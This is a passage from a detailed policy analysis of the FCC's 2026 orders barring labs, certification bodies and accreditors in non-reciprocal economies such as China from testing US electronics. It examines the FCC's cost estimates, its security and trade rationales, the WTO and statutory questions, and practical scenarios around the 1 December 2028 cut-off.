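It then did the same for labs in other reciprocal economies. Ten per cent of 1,442 is 144, which adds about $552,000. The footnote mislabels the 1,442 as labs, but the calculation uses the figure as a number of applications.

The estimated $16,000 cost of reporting where staff work is based on one hour of a bookkeeper's time, at about $50, for each of the 603 labs and 39 TCBs every two years.

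The 32-hour figure is harder to defend. The FCC assumed that an applicant spends about eight hours answering questions "during the PAG review" and that the review lasts four weeks, then multiplied the two. That is right only if the applicant spends eight hours every week, which the FCC neither states in the footnote nor supports with evidence there. If eight hours is the total, the saving falls by three quarters.

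The mismatch between 3,369 PAG applications and 1,202 PAG "items" matters here too. One phone can involve several items, so there should be more items than applications. The FCC offers no source for the 10% either. Changing the assumptions gives the following results:

| Assumption | Saving per year |
|---|---|
| The FCC's own figures | about $772,000 |
| American labs and TCBs only | about $219,000 |
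| Eight hours saved per application instead of 32 | about $193,000 |
| 1,202 applications in all instead of 3,369, in the same proportions | about $275,000 |
| Eight hours and 1,202 applications | about $69,000 |

All of these are more than $16,000. At the FCC's rate of $3,840, the faster route would cover the reporting cost if it helped only five applications a year.

A more basic problem is that the FCC calculated the saving from "waiving this review". That fits a device whose category comes off the PAG list, but not one that moves to a faster queue, because the applicant may still have to answer the same questions. Such an applicant gains an earlier launch, and the FCC put no dollar value on that. For a popular phone, a few weeks of extra sales could easily be worth more than the whole $770,000. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to the size of the benefit, although the FCC is probably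 right that the benefit exceeds the small cost it counted.

### The proposal to exclude labs by location

Under the proposal, the FCC would refuse or withdraw recognition of any lab that "is located in" a non-reciprocal economy or tests from within one. The same would apply to TCBs and accreditation bodies. Ownership would not matter, so an American company's branch in Shenzhen would lose recognition, as its Chinese competitors would.

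A country could count as reciprocal through any of the eight MRAs in which the FCC takes part, or through a trade agreement in which each side promises to treat the other's testing bodies no less favourably than its own. The FCC listed 17 countries with free trade agreements of this kind, including Australia, Chile and South Korea. It also counted nine of President Trump's newer Agreements on Reciprocal Trade but named only eight partners: Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia and Malaysia. El Salvador and Guatemala are on both lists, so the lists cover 23 countries in total. OET would keep the official list up to date.

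The draft rule does not mention China. Based on the agreements listed in April, it would also have excluded labs in India, Switzerland and Ukraine, which the FCC treats as having no MRA and which are on neither trade list. Indonesia also has no MRA, according to the FCC, but would qualify through its new trade agreement.

The FCC asked whether to go further and exclude labs elsewhere that a non-reciprocal economy owns, controls or has under its "jurisdiction or direction". Depending on what "jurisdiction" means, that could affect a lab in Germany with a parent company in China. The Telecommunications Industry Association asked for a narrow definition in comments filed in June, having raised the point earlier in TIA (2026). The FCC also left open the option of excluding only labs in, or under, foreign adversary countries.

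Some of the drafting in Appendix B was loose. One clause would bar an accreditation body that "conducts accreditation in" a non-reciprocal country. All three bodies that accredit labs in China are American. Read literally, the clause would disqualify them from accrediting labs in the United States if they kept accrediting labs in China. A companion clause uses "from within", which would not disqualify them and is more likely what the FCC meant.

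### A phase-out and a $20,000 fee

In its April publicity, the FCC promised to phase the labs out over two years, but it did not put that period into the proposed rule. Instead, it asked whether a delay was needed and whether it should last one year or some other period. It also asked whether to end recognition for all the labs on one date or let each lab's recognition expire when it came up for renewal. The two-year grace period was therefore a stated intention that did not bind the FCC.

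The FCC might make testing in non-reciprocal economies less attractive. Appendix B adds a $20,000 charge to a fee table where the next highest amount is $140. The FCC asked whether the charge should rise over time or vary with the applicant's sales, and whether the money should pay for audits or for training American engineers. Other options were a mandatory waiting period and more checks after a product goes on sale.

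The fee would have far exceeded the benefits of the fast lane. Thirty-nine applications at $20,000 each come to $780,000, more than the FCC expected the whole order to save in a year. The draft wording also conflicted with the rest of the proposal, because it would have charged for "Device Testing in Non-MRA Country". A company that tested a product in Bangladesh, which has a reciprocal trade agreement but no MRA, would apparently have had to pay.

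The FCC's remaining questions were about intellectual property and its own databases. It asked what protects a company's designs during testing, and whether MRAs and trade agreements "meaningfully reduce the risk" of theft. An MRA is an agreement to accept test results, which does not obviously protect against spying.

### No estimate of the cost of a ban

The FCC did not estimate what the exclusion would cost. It had left the cost of moving tests to the United States out of its $770,000 estimate for the fast lane because companies would move only if they saw an advantage. That is reasonable for a voluntary scheme, but a ban would force companies to move their testing even if doing so lost them money, so the estimate can't support the proposal.

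US law requires agencies to consider how their proposals affect small businesses, and the FCC did this in Appendix D. It acknowledged that limits on location "may require entities to relocate or adjust operations", but gave no figure for the expense or the number of products involved. The FCC counted 136 small firms among 155 American makers of broadcasting and wireless equipment. It also counted marketing consultants and more than 3,500 small medical laboratories, but its table has no row for labs that test electronics. It discussed the interests of only one business, Cetecom, a testing company that had complained of unfair pricing by overseas labs and would probably gain from the ban.

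The FCC instead asked companies and the public to estimate the costs. TIA asked the FCC for more analysis of how the proposal would limit testing capacity worldwide, because its members needed that analysis to revise their testing arrangements.

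## The reasons the FCC gave and the objections it heard

On the day of the October vote, Carr defended the ban mainly as a security measure. According to *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics*, he said that labs see confidential information about new products months before launch and could steal designs or let insecure equipment into the country. In April he had put more weight on trade and oversight. He wanted other countries to accept American labs' work in return and the FCC to have real authority over anyone testing for the American market. Supporters outside the FCC added that the United States should not depend on one country for so much of its testing.

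### Leaks of unreleased designs

A lab that tests a new phone receives samples and technical documents before the phone is announced. An employee could sell them to a competitor, or the state could demand them. The Justice Department's National Security Division warned the FCC about this in a letter of 13 May 2025. According to the FCC, the division said foreign adversaries inside the approval system could exploit it on a broad scale, potentially taking intellectual property and business intelligence from American companies.

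The division chairs the committee that advises the FCC on foreign participation in American telecommunications, so its opinion carries weight. But the FCC quotes it only on what could happen and cites no actual leak. The letter also predates the 2025 order by nine days and was about foreign adversaries infiltrating the system. It supports removing state-owned labs better than it supports removing an independent lab in Shenzhen, let alone one in Switzerland, which the April proposal would also have excluded.

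In a footnote, the FCC offered one story about copying, from Patrick McGee's book *Apple in China* (2025). In April 2018, Apple executives were stunned at how quickly Huawei, Oppo and Vivo had imitated the iPhone X. Kevan Parekh, now Apple's chief financial officer, said the rival phones resembled it down to the wallpaper, the portrait lighting controls and the how-to videos.

The FCC mentions no test lab in this story. The iPhone X had been on sale since the previous November, so Apple's rivals could buy one, and anyone could watch the videos. A lab does not need a phone's wallpaper to test its radio. If the rivals did have inside information, it is at least as likely to have come from a parts supplier or an assembly plant as from a lab.

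If a Chinese factory is going to build the product anyway, moving the tests to Texas generally removes only the smaller security risk. The factory has the design files, the parts list and thousands of finished units, while the lab has a few samples and some paperwork. CTA told the FCC in June 2026 that suppliers often manage testing inside their factories, and that sending products elsewhere could create new security risks. It did not specify those risks, though shipping prototypes is an obvious one.

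The argument about theft is stronger for a company that builds its products in Mexico but tests them in Shenzhen, because the lab may be the only place in China where anyone sees the design. A busy lab also handles products from many competing companies, while a factory has access only to the products it builds. Shenzhen STS, one of the labs the FCC accused of copying test data, was associated with about 4,100 applications. An intelligence service could learn a lot there about what American companies were about to launch. The FCC did not estimate how many products reach China only for testing. In April it was still asking whether theft was "a significant enough risk" to justify a ban.

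FDD made the main argument for treating private labs in China like state-owned ones. It told the FCC in July 2026 that Beijing can coerce even American and allied firms operating in China, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. In April, the FCC had accepted the weaker claim that a government has the most power over labs it owns but can also influence other labs when it has jurisdiction over their staff and testing.

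This is a reason to care about a lab's location, although the same law applies to factories in China. FDD, which believes the law follows Chinese companies abroad, wrote in August 2025 that moving a lab out of China would not remove the risk. On that view, a rule based on location alone would miss a private Chinese company that opened a lab in Malaysia, even though the company would be just as exposed to pressure from Beijing.

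CTA drew the opposite conclusion from the fact that location is a weak test. Grossman, Brzytwa and Nemeth (2025), in *Comments of Consumer Technology Association*, argued that an independent lab abroad would probably be less risky than an American lab controlled by a prohibited entity. That is plausible, but the 2025 order already bars the American lab in this example. The comparison shows that location is a poor replacement for the ownership rules, but not whether it would be a useful addition to them.

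### Insecure equipment

Nathan Simington, then an FCC commissioner, said in May 2025 that foreign adversaries "may be exploiting" the certification system to approve equipment that would fail a full FCC review. Communications Daily's *Bad Labs and Other Items Cleared by FCC in Unanimous Votes* (2025) also quotes Carr, who acknowledged that labs had historically checked technical matters such as power levels and spectrum bands but called the labs a "potential loophole" in national security.

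A dishonest lab could do some damage even within those technical limits. It could understate a device's power, so that the device interferes with other signals. It could also leave a transmitter out of its report, such as a cellular radio hidden in a security camera to send out video while bypassing the owner's home network. If the radio happened to transmit during the test, a corrupt lab could ignore a signal that a careful lab might notice. A lab could also help a company on the Covered List pass off its equipment as someone else's. The TCB works largely from the lab's report and might not discover any of this.

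FDD went further, telling the FCC that adversaries with access to labs and TCBs could introduce vulnerabilities "at scale". It is hard to see how a lab would do that, since it handles only a few samples, which the manufacturer does not normally sell, and has no control over the production line. Someone who wanted to put a back door into a million routers would do it in the chips, the software or the factory. An honest American lab would probably miss the back door too, because radio tests do not examine software.

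The documented cases, SLG-CPC and Shenzhen STS, involve copied measurements. They show that a bad report can get through, but the FCC did not accuse either lab of hiding a security flaw and has not described a case in which a lab knowingly passed equipment designed for spying. In its 2025 order, the FCC found only that listed entities "have the potential to undermine" the programme. Trusty (2026) went further in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*, writing that the place where a device is tested can have "profound implications" for security and privacy, but she gave no example.

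In a footnote, the FCC quotes a more persuasive argument for considering a lab's location, made by the Consumer Product Safety Commission. When that agency withdrew Chinese labs' accreditation in January 2026, it said that China lacked independent oversight and meaningful protection for whistleblowers. It argued that a regulator cannot rely on labs' own assurances and paperwork in such a country. This argument holds even without espionage, because it applies equally to a lab that cuts corners to save money. The copied reports illustrate the problem, since both labs had passed an American accreditor's assessment.

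The FCC's April order gave no error rates by country. Labs in China do more than 80% of the testing, so they would produce most of the bad reports even if they were no worse than labs elsewhere.

### Labs beyond the reach of American law

The FCC can require an American lab to answer its questions and can go to court if the lab refuses, but it has a harder time with a company abroad. Under the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on delivering legal papers in other countries, the sender generally has to go through an office of the receiving government, which can be slow. In April the FCC wrote that foreign actors from non-reciprocal economies had "abused the protections" of this treaty to escape responsibility for repeated violations.

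As evidence, the FCC cited its case against Eken, a Chinese maker of doorbell cameras. In 2024 the FCC proposed the maximum civil penalty against Eken for false certifications in its applications for approval. In the same document, it discussed earlier penalties against foreign companies that it had been unable to serve in time. But Eken is a manufacturer, and the FCC named no lab that had used the treaty in this way. Under the new rules, Eken could have its doorbells tested in Taiwan or California and still be just as difficult to serve with legal papers.

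The FCC also has leverage over labs that it lacks over many manufacturers, because a lab needs FCC recognition to stay in the business. SLG-CPC answered the FCC's questions about its copied data, and CVC's Shenzhen lab lost its recognition after it stopped replying. The FCC did not have to collect a fine or win a case in a Chinese court to get either result. Fines and criminal prosecution are much harder to use against a lab in China, so a lab that commits fraud there risks its American business and perhaps little else.

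The argument also does not clearly separate China from the countries whose labs the FCC would keep. The FCC wrote that actors in reciprocal economies are "similarly bound" by the agreements their governments have signed. Mutual recognition agreements do help, since they give the United States a procedure for contesting the competence of another country's certification bodies. But the clauses that the FCC quotes from trade agreements forbid discrimination against the other side's testing bodies. They would not let the FCC compel a lab in Cambodia to hand over its records.

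### Equal treatment for American labs

In April Carr complained that most testing took place in countries that "refuse any reciprocal agreement" with the United States. He said a country should sign one if it wants the FCC to recognise its labs. RF Safety Laboratory, a testing company, had suggested the narrower step of withholding recognition from labs in countries that require local testing before a product can go on sale. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, wanted the FCC to reconsider its 2025 decision not to distinguish between countries with and without a mutual recognition agreement (MRA). CKC Certification Services proposed that the United States first seek an MRA with China and restrict Chinese labs only if Beijing refused.

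China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) gives a different account of who refused. On 30 October 2026 a spokesperson said that China had repeatedly proposed talks on a bilateral MRA and that the American side had "responded negatively", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026). The statement gives neither the dates nor the terms of these proposals. In April the FCC did not describe any offer that China had turned down.

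Both sides could be telling the truth. China may have offered talks on terms that the US thought worthless, for example if American labs would have gained little work. But the US Trade Representative, not the FCC, generally negotiates mutual recognition agreements. If that office does not want one with China, Chinese labs cannot meet the FCC's condition, whatever China offers.

Reciprocity is nevertheless the reason that best fits the distinction the FCC drew between countries in April. Security does not explain why labs in Bangladesh would keep their eligibility while labs in India and Switzerland would lose it. A trade condition does, because Bangladesh had signed an agreement promising equal treatment. The word "reciprocal" slightly overstates the arrangement, though, since the clause the FCC quotes from the Malaysian agreement requires Malaysia to treat American testing bodies no worse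 than its own but places no duty on the United States.

Six trade associations, including CTA and the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), warned the FCC in September 2025 that bans based only on location would encourage other countries to restrict American companies. They also accused some supporters of wider restrictions of promoting "short-sighted commercial interests". The accusation has some merit, since testing companies outside China stand to gain customers. The associations were also defending commercial interests, as their members pay for the tests.

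Zhang Haiyan, a professor at Zhejiang Financial College, made a harsher version of the charge in a Yicai opinion article, *FCC's Ban on Chinese Testing Labs Marks Shift From Blocking Products* (2026). Zhang called the policy "industrial suppression" framed in the language of national security, and saw the faster route for trusted labs as a way to win American allies over to containing China. Carr was open about the industrial aim, saying in his April statement that he hoped the rules would bring testing back to the United States.

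### Dependence on one country

FDD made the fullest case on resilience in August 2025. It argued that each company that tests near its Chinese factory makes it harder for others to leave China. It also argued that if a military crisis in the Indo-Pacific cut off access to China, American companies would lose their factories and labs there at the same time. FDD warned of shortages that could reach even weapons manufacturers.

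Losing the factories would be a much bigger problem than losing the labs. Products that already have FCC approval keep it when a lab closes, so shops could keep selling them while stocks lasted. The labs would matter most in the following months, when companies were moving production to other countries and redesigning products to use different parts. Many of the changed products would need new tests, and if most of the world's experienced labs were in China, companies would have to wait for them. FDD's concern is reasonable for that period, though the FCC did not model it.

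Some of the proposed alternatives have the same weakness. FDD recommended faster recognition for labs in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which could all be caught up in a regional crisis. Grossman and colleagues argued against the ban on the grounds that labs spread across the world make supply chains more resilient. This is true in principle, but the labs are not very spread out when one country does more than four-fifths of the work.

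The FCC's evidence on this point was partly circular, because it cited a shortage that it had caused. In April it wrote that its removal of labs had reduced the supply of testing and "highlighted the risk in relying on foreign test labs". Companies that depend on Chinese labs do face the risk that those labs will suddenly be excluded, but so far it is the US government that has excluded them.

### Audits and sampling instead of a ban

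Few commenters defended the system as it was. Testing companies and manufacturers responded to the FCC's May 2025 questions by proposing closer supervision of individual labs, TCBs and products. Several branches of Eurofins, a European testing group, filed separate comments, which did not all ask for the same thing.

| Proposed by | What the FCC should do |
|---|---|
| SGS North America | Choose which approvals to audit, write directly to the companies that hold them, and close each case itself |
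| CTA | Investigate any TCB that approves products without proper testing |
| Eurofins branches | Monitor the busiest labs and TCBs, and those in foreign adversary countries; carry out more audits; review impartiality |
| Sporton | Suspend labs, TCBs and manufacturers that break the rules; seize and recall products |
| A2LA | Let only American accreditors with FCC approval assess labs in non-MRA countries |

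The first four are from the FCC's summary of the comments. Communications Daily's *Early Commenters Advise Caution on FCC's Revised Lab Rules* (2025) reports A2LA's proposal, which would have changed little because the approved accreditors for those countries were already American. A2LA is one of them, so it also stood to lose work. Jeremy Eugene Hackman, who said he had found several non-compliant products on the American market, asked for checks on randomly chosen devices in the field.

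Random checks are probably the best of these ideas for catching false test reports. If an independent engineer buys the earbuds in a shop and measures them again, the first lab's location matters little. In June 2026, CTA asked the FCC to implement the April order's measures before adding restrictions on lab location.

Sampling finished products would not reveal that a lab had leaked a design, because the leak would not change the product. It also would not open the Chinese market to American labs. Closer supervision is therefore a good substitute for a ban only if the main worry is bad testing.

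### The comments of summer 2026

By the time the FCC asked about the exclusion itself, some opponents had begun to negotiate over the terms. TIA had signed the September 2025 letter against bans based on location. Its *Comments of the Telecommunications Industry Association* (2026) supported the goal of bringing critical technology work to the United States and focused on how the FCC should carry out the plan. TIA asked the FCC to give every recognised lab at least 24 months after the rules took effect. It also suggested reducing the demand for testing, for example by requiring lab tests for fewer low-emission devices and making it easier to approve groups of related products.

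CTA still opposed the exclusion, calling a rule based only on location "overbroad". If the FCC went ahead, CTA wanted a transition of at least three years, no effect on products already approved, and a quick way for labs and TCBs to get transition plans approved if they addressed the security concerns. It noted that the government had created conditional approvals for some foreign drones and routers that would otherwise have been banned. For connected cars, the Commerce Department had delayed some requirements by two years for software and five for hardware.

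FDD asked the FCC to go beyond the basic proposal and also exclude labs outside a non-reciprocal economy that were under its ownership, control or jurisdiction. TIA worried that a broad reading of "jurisdiction" could affect companies that merely do business in China.

A Chinese lab urged caution and warned of disruption to American supply chains (Cole, 2026, *Chinese Testing Lab Urges FCC Caution On 'Reciprocal' Rule*). In June, a trade group for commercial, scientific and testing laboratories in the United States asked the FCC to tailor the rule's language narrowly (Law360, *FCC Urged To Revise Test Rule Language*). The clause on accreditation bodies was loosely worded and an obvious candidate for redrafting.

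### World Trade Organization rules

When China's market regulator complained under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, the FCC replied only about its rule on reporting where labs' staff work. It did not discuss whether excluding labs by country would break the agreement.

The FCC's answer, that the provisions do not cover the accreditation of testing bodies, has some merit. Article 5.1.1, which the FCC cited, requires a country's approval procedures to give foreign suppliers of products access on terms no less favourable than those for domestic suppliers of similar goods. A lab in Shenzhen that tests phones does not supply them, so the article does not appear to protect it. A Chinese phone maker might have a better claim, because it would have to send its prototypes abroad while an American competitor could test at home. The FCC could reply that an American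 company building phones in Shenzhen faces the same rule.

Grossman and colleagues relied on Article 2.2, under which technical regulations must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. National security is one of the aims listed, so the dispute would be about whether the ban is necessary, and the availability of audits and sampling as alternatives would help the FCC's opponents. But Article 2.2 applies to rules about products. Article 5 covers testing and approval procedures, and sets a similar limit on how strict they can be.

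Article 6 addresses the dispute most directly, but it is mostly voluntary. It encourages governments to be willing to negotiate MRAs when others ask, and to let foreign testing bodies take part in their approval systems on equal terms. If MOFCOM's account of its rejected proposals is right, the United States has ignored that encouragement but has not necessarily broken a rule. The FCC also quoted the US Trade Representative's finding that China has itself long violated WTO rules. That may explain Washington's lack of sympathy, but it does not affect whether the American measure is lawful.

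### The FCC's legal authority

The FCC's strongest legal basis is section 302 of the Communications Act, which lets the agency authorise private organisations to test and certify equipment. The agency can also set the qualifications it considers appropriate for them. A requirement that labs be honest, competent and open to inspection fits easily within that power. The FCC also cited the Secure Equipment Act of 2021, under which it refuses to approve equipment on the Covered List.

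Preventing the theft of designs is further from the purpose of a law about radio interference. The FCC wrote that the issue falls "squarely within the purview of spectrum innovation", as well as national security and the integrity of the approval system. The link to spectrum innovation is weak, and since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges must interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency. The reciprocity argument is even more vulnerable to a legal challenge. Section 302 does not mention opening foreign markets to American companies, and the FCC cited the president's trade policy to support that aim.

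A challenger could also cite the 2025 order, in which the FCC declined to exclude labs in non-MRA countries because its ownership rules "mitigate[d] the potential" for threats from labs abroad. The FCC did say it intended to revisit that decision. An agency may change its mind if it gives a reasoned explanation, and the copied test data could be part of one. The FCC would have more trouble explaining on security grounds why it trusts a lab in Bangladesh more than one in Switzerland.

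Judges are often reluctant to second-guess the government on national security, and the FCC has quoted the Supreme Court's statement that no governmental interest is more compelling. That reluctance would help the FCC most in defending its exclusion of China and least in defending its exclusion of the other countries. Opponents have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review an FCC order of this kind, and that period had not ended in early December 2026.

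## The October 2026 order: what it bans, where and when

The October 2026 order made the April proposal binding. Xinhua reported that from 1 December 2028 the FCC will stop recognising test labs, TCBs and accreditation bodies located in non-reciprocal economies. The order also prohibits anyone from testing, certifying or accrediting for the FCC in those economies. News accounts agree on these main terms but leave some details open, including a few that matter a lot to a company whose product is still being tested on that date.

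The FCC shut out some Chinese labs in 2025 and all of them in 2026, as Caixin's *美国投票禁止中国实验室认证输美电子产品* (2026) reported. Under the 2026 order, a lab can lose its recognition without any tie to the Chinese state. The Star's *US bans Chinese labs from testing electronics ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) described the measure as aimed at facilities with alleged links to the Chinese military, which fits the 2025 order better. Caixin had reported in May that more than a hundred Chinese labs could lose their recognition.

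### Two prohibitions

Under the first prohibition, labs lose their FCC recognition. On 30 November 2028, a company can still send a phone to a recognised private lab in Shenzhen and use the report in its application. From 1 December, the lab is off the FCC's list, and a TCB can't grant certification based on any new measurements the lab makes.

The second prohibition concerns where the testing takes place. Without it, a recognised German lab might rent a test chamber in Shenzhen, fly in two engineers and submit the results under its own name. It is less clear whether the prohibition covers remote work, such as an engineer in Shenzhen writing up measurements that colleagues made in Taiwan, or running the equipment there over the internet. Labs now have to report where their testing staff work, so the FCC would at least know which labs to ask about this.

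The order changes very little for TCBs, because they could already operate only in the United States or a country with an MRA. Accreditation bodies have more at stake. A loosely worded clause in the April draft could have disqualified American accreditors altogether, but Xinhua's summary of the order mentions only "FCC-related" accreditation. If that wording is accurate, an American accreditor can still assess a Shenzhen lab that tests for other markets and loses only the FCC work.

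### The vote

The FCC announced on 7 October that it would vote on 29 October (Shepardson, 2026, *US FCC to vote to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics*). The vote was unanimous, according to Neenan.

Carr gave mainly security reasons. He called the labs "a critical gateway into American communications infrastructure" in remarks that Reuters quoted, and said they could steal designs, pass insecure equipment and disrupt communications networks. He presumably meant disruption through equipment that a lab had wrongly passed, since a lab has no connection to a network.

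The other two commissioners had already backed the proposal in April. Trusty gave security reasons. Anna Gomez, a Democrat, approved it without a separate statement (FCC, 2026). The location rule therefore had support from both parties, as the ownership rules did.

### What changed after April

In April the FCC had left many of the terms open. The October order settled the most important ones, though not all of the answers have been reported:

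| Question | April 2026 proposal | October 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| When does recognition end? | After one year or some other period | 1 December 2028 |
| Does it end for all labs at once? | Either on one date or as each lab comes up for renewal | On one date |
| Which places does it cover? | All non-reciprocal economies, or only foreign adversaries | All non-reciprocal economies |
| Does it cover labs elsewhere with Chinese owners? | The FCC asked for comment | Not reported |
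| Is there a $20,000 charge for testing in these places? | In the draft fee table | Not reported |

The date roughly matches the FCC's statement on 8 April that it would phase the labs out over two years. But it is more a cut-off than a phase-out, since nothing in the news accounts suggests that labs must reduce their work in stages.

The cut-off comes 25 months after the vote. CTA had wanted at least three years. TIA had asked for at least 24 months from the day the rules took effect, and will probably get slightly less. The April order took effect about six and a half weeks after the vote. If the October rules take as long, they will take effect in mid-December 2026, leaving labs about 23 and a half months. If they take three and a half months, as the 2025 order did, labs will have about 21 and a half. The shortfall hardly matters in practice, because labs and their customers have known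 the date since October.

Setting a single date for all the labs has a bigger effect, because every company that wants to use a Chinese lab one last time faces the same deadline. If the FCC had let each lab's recognition expire at renewal, some labs would have stopped testing for the American market much earlier than others, and their customers would have moved gradually. To keep its American business until the deadline, each lab in China also needs to pass at least one more assessment, because accreditation bodies reassess labs at least every two years.

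The $20,000 charge could persuade companies to leave sooner, but it would have no purpose after December 2028, when nobody could submit such tests. The October order probably left it out, since neither Reuters nor Xinhua mentions it, and a charge of that size on more than four-fifths of certifications would have been big news. PRIA, a service that tracks regulations, reports in *FCC Links Telecom Labs to Trade Deals for Security Boost* that the April document also proposed making approval records searchable in machine-readable form. The FCC could adopt that proposal at any time, with or without the ban.

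### Which economies qualify

Reuters described the excluded countries as those that "deny reciprocal treatment" to American labs. That makes it sound as though each of them had refused something. Under the April definition, a country is non-reciprocal simply because it has no qualifying agreement with the United States, whether or not anyone ever proposed one. Xinhua's account uses the same term, "non-reciprocal economies", so the lists that the FCC published in April are the best guide to who is in and who is out:

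| Agreement with the United States | Economies |
|---|---|
| MRA with a single country | Israel, Japan, Mexico, United Kingdom |
| MRA with the European Union | All 27 member states |
| MRA with the European Free Trade Association | Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway |
| MRA through APEC | Members that apply it with the United States, such as Canada, Singapore and Taiwan |
| MRA through the Organization of American States | Members that apply it with the United States |
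| Free trade agreement | 17 countries, including Australia, Chile, El Salvador, Guatemala and South Korea |
| Agreement on Reciprocal Trade | Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Malaysia |
| None of these | China, India, Switzerland, Ukraine and others |

Switzerland is in the last group even though it belongs to the European Free Trade Association. The American agreement covers only the three members of the association that are also in the European Economic Area, which Switzerland has not joined.

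The APEC agreement causes the most confusion. It takes effect between two members only after they agree to apply it to each other, so China can belong to APEC without qualifying. The same condition matters for several places in Asia where a company might want to move its testing.

Taiwan qualifies. It takes part in APEC as Chinese Taipei, and its labs already test for the American market through the APEC agreement. The FCC's wording allows for this because it refers to "economies" and, in *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), to "territories". A rule about countries would have raised the question of Taiwan's status.

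India does not qualify, and neither does Thailand, which belongs to APEC but has no MRA in effect. The status of Vietnam and the Philippines is less certain. Both belong to APEC, but neither was on the FCC's April lists of trade partners. A lab in either country would need the APEC agreement to be in effect with the United States, or a new trade agreement. A company should check the FCC's own list before it signs a contract with a lab there.

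Hong Kong is the hardest case because it has its own seat in APEC, so the FCC could in principle treat it separately from the mainland. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported in April that the proposal would remove every lab in China and Hong Kong. The FCC also counts Hong Kong as part of China when it identifies foreign adversaries under its ownership rules. That is a different test, but it would be odd for the FCC to trust Hong Kong's labs while regarding its government as a foreign adversary. The safest assumption is that Hong Kong's labs lose their recognition with the rest.

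Under the April proposal, OET, the FCC's engineering office, would update the list of qualifying countries, so a country that signs a qualifying agreement before December 2028 could keep its labs eligible. A country could also drop off the list if its agreement lapsed. That is a risk for a company that moves its testing to a country like Bangladesh, which qualifies only through a recent trade deal.

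### A phone tested in November 2028 and approved in January 2029

Suppose a lab in Shenzhen finishes testing a phone on 20 November 2028. The company applies to a TCB in Germany, but the phone uses a new antenna system and needs pre-approval guidance from FCC staff. The TCB is not ready to grant certification until 10 January 2029, by which time the lab has lost its recognition.

The news accounts don't say whether the ban applies according to the date of the test, the application or the grant. When the FCC earlier withdrew recognition from state-owned labs, it refused their new measurements but still accepted those they had made before the withdrawal. If it does the same in 2028, the German TCB can approve the company's phone.

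Even then the company is taking a risk. If FCC staff ask for one more measurement in December, the Shenzhen lab can't provide it. The company would have to find another lab at short notice, and that lab might not want to add to someone else's report without repeating much of the work. A government shutdown like the one in autumn 2025 would make delays more likely, because FCC staff would stop reviewing these applications. A careful company would finish its last tests in China by the summer.

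### A device already on sale

Earbuds approved in 2025 on the basis of a Shenzhen lab's report can stay on sale after December 2028. The order ends the recognition of labs, and nothing in the accounts of it suggests that the FCC will cancel existing approvals. The manufacturer can keep importing the earbuds as long as they match the approved design.

If the company redesigns its devices, it may have to test them again. FCC rules allow small changes without a new application, but a change that makes the radio emissions worse requires new test data, and a larger change requires a new certification. After the cut-off, a lab in the United States or a reciprocal economy would have to do those tests.

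Older approvals could also remain useful for a long time because many products use a ready-made Wi-Fi or Bluetooth module with its own certification. A laptop maker that installs such a module in 2029 can usually rely on the existing approval for the radio, even if a Chinese lab tested the module in 2027. Module makers therefore have a good reason to get as many modules as possible approved before the deadline.

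The order will also change checks on products already in shops. TCBs currently send most samples back to the lab that first tested the product. After the cut-off, the earbuds' TCB will presumably need a different lab, since testing samples is also work for the FCC. This could be one of the order's more useful effects.

### A Chinese-owned private lab in Malaysia

A lab opened near Penang by a private Chinese company would pass the location test, because Malaysia qualifies through its trade agreement. It would also pass the ownership test in the 2025 order if the company had no disqualifying tie to the Chinese state or to a listed firm.

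Reuters and Xinhua both describe a rule about labs *in* certain places, so by their accounts the FCC can recognise this lab. But the April document asked whether to exclude labs elsewhere that a non-reciprocal economy "owns, controls" or has under its jurisdiction. If the FCC adopted a broad version of that, the lab could lose its recognition because its parent company is subject to Chinese law. Unlike in the other three cases, the outcome could depend on a single word of the rule, and the investment at stake is much larger than the cost of a few weeks of testing.

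### A German company's lab in Shanghai

Under the October order, a lab in Shanghai loses its recognition on 1 December 2028 because of its location, even if a German company owns all of it and has run it without complaint for 20 years. The lab would have passed the ownership test, which is why many Western testing companies could keep working in China after 2025.

The German company keeps its recognised labs in Germany and can send its customers there. Its engineers in Shanghai can probably still help a factory find faults in a prototype before the official tests. Xinhua wrote that the rules will prohibit "FCC-related testing" in non-reciprocal economies, which could in theory include this. But a trial run produces no report for the FCC, and the agency would find it difficult to detect one or justify objecting to it.

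### What the order leaves alone

Companies can still make their products in China. A phone assembled in Shenzhen remains eligible for approval if a lab in Taiwan, Texas or another qualifying place tests it. Labs in China can also keep testing products for Europe and other markets, where the FCC has no authority.

Other FCC measures restrict Chinese equipment. The agency banned imports of new models of Chinese drones in December 2025 and has also banned new models of consumer routers made in China. In July 2026 it voted to refuse approval to devices with a "smart" component (hardware that contains logic) from a company on the Covered List, according to LexBlog's *FCC tightens rules for covered entities components* (2026). If a new router model from a Chinese factory is covered by the import ban, testing it in California does not exempt it.

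In the same July document, the FCC proposed dividing the Covered List into entries based on who makes a product and entries based on where it is made. It is thus considering the same change for equipment that it has now made for labs, from rules based on ownership to rules based on location.

SDoC products, whose suppliers declare compliance themselves, also seem to be outside the order, since Neenan describes a ban on Chinese labs in the FCC's certification programme for wireless devices. If so, a company could keep testing an ordinary computer monitor in Shenzhen after 2028. Xinhua's phrase "FCC-related testing" again leaves some doubt, because it could cover SDoC if the FCC meant it literally. The FCC's 2025 ownership ban did extend to SDoC.

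On this reading, Reuters is only partly right to list computers among the affected devices. A laptop has a Wi-Fi radio that needs certification, but its maker can usually declare for itself that the processor and other circuits comply. Only the radio tests would have to move out of China, though a company might well prefer to have one lab do everything.

### Faster approvals and the period before the cut-off

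The FCC also streamlined approvals for devices tested in the United States or in countries that "do not pose national security risks", Reuters reported. The change appears to build on the faster route for Trusted Test Labs in the April order, but Reuters doesn't explain which steps the FCC removed in October.

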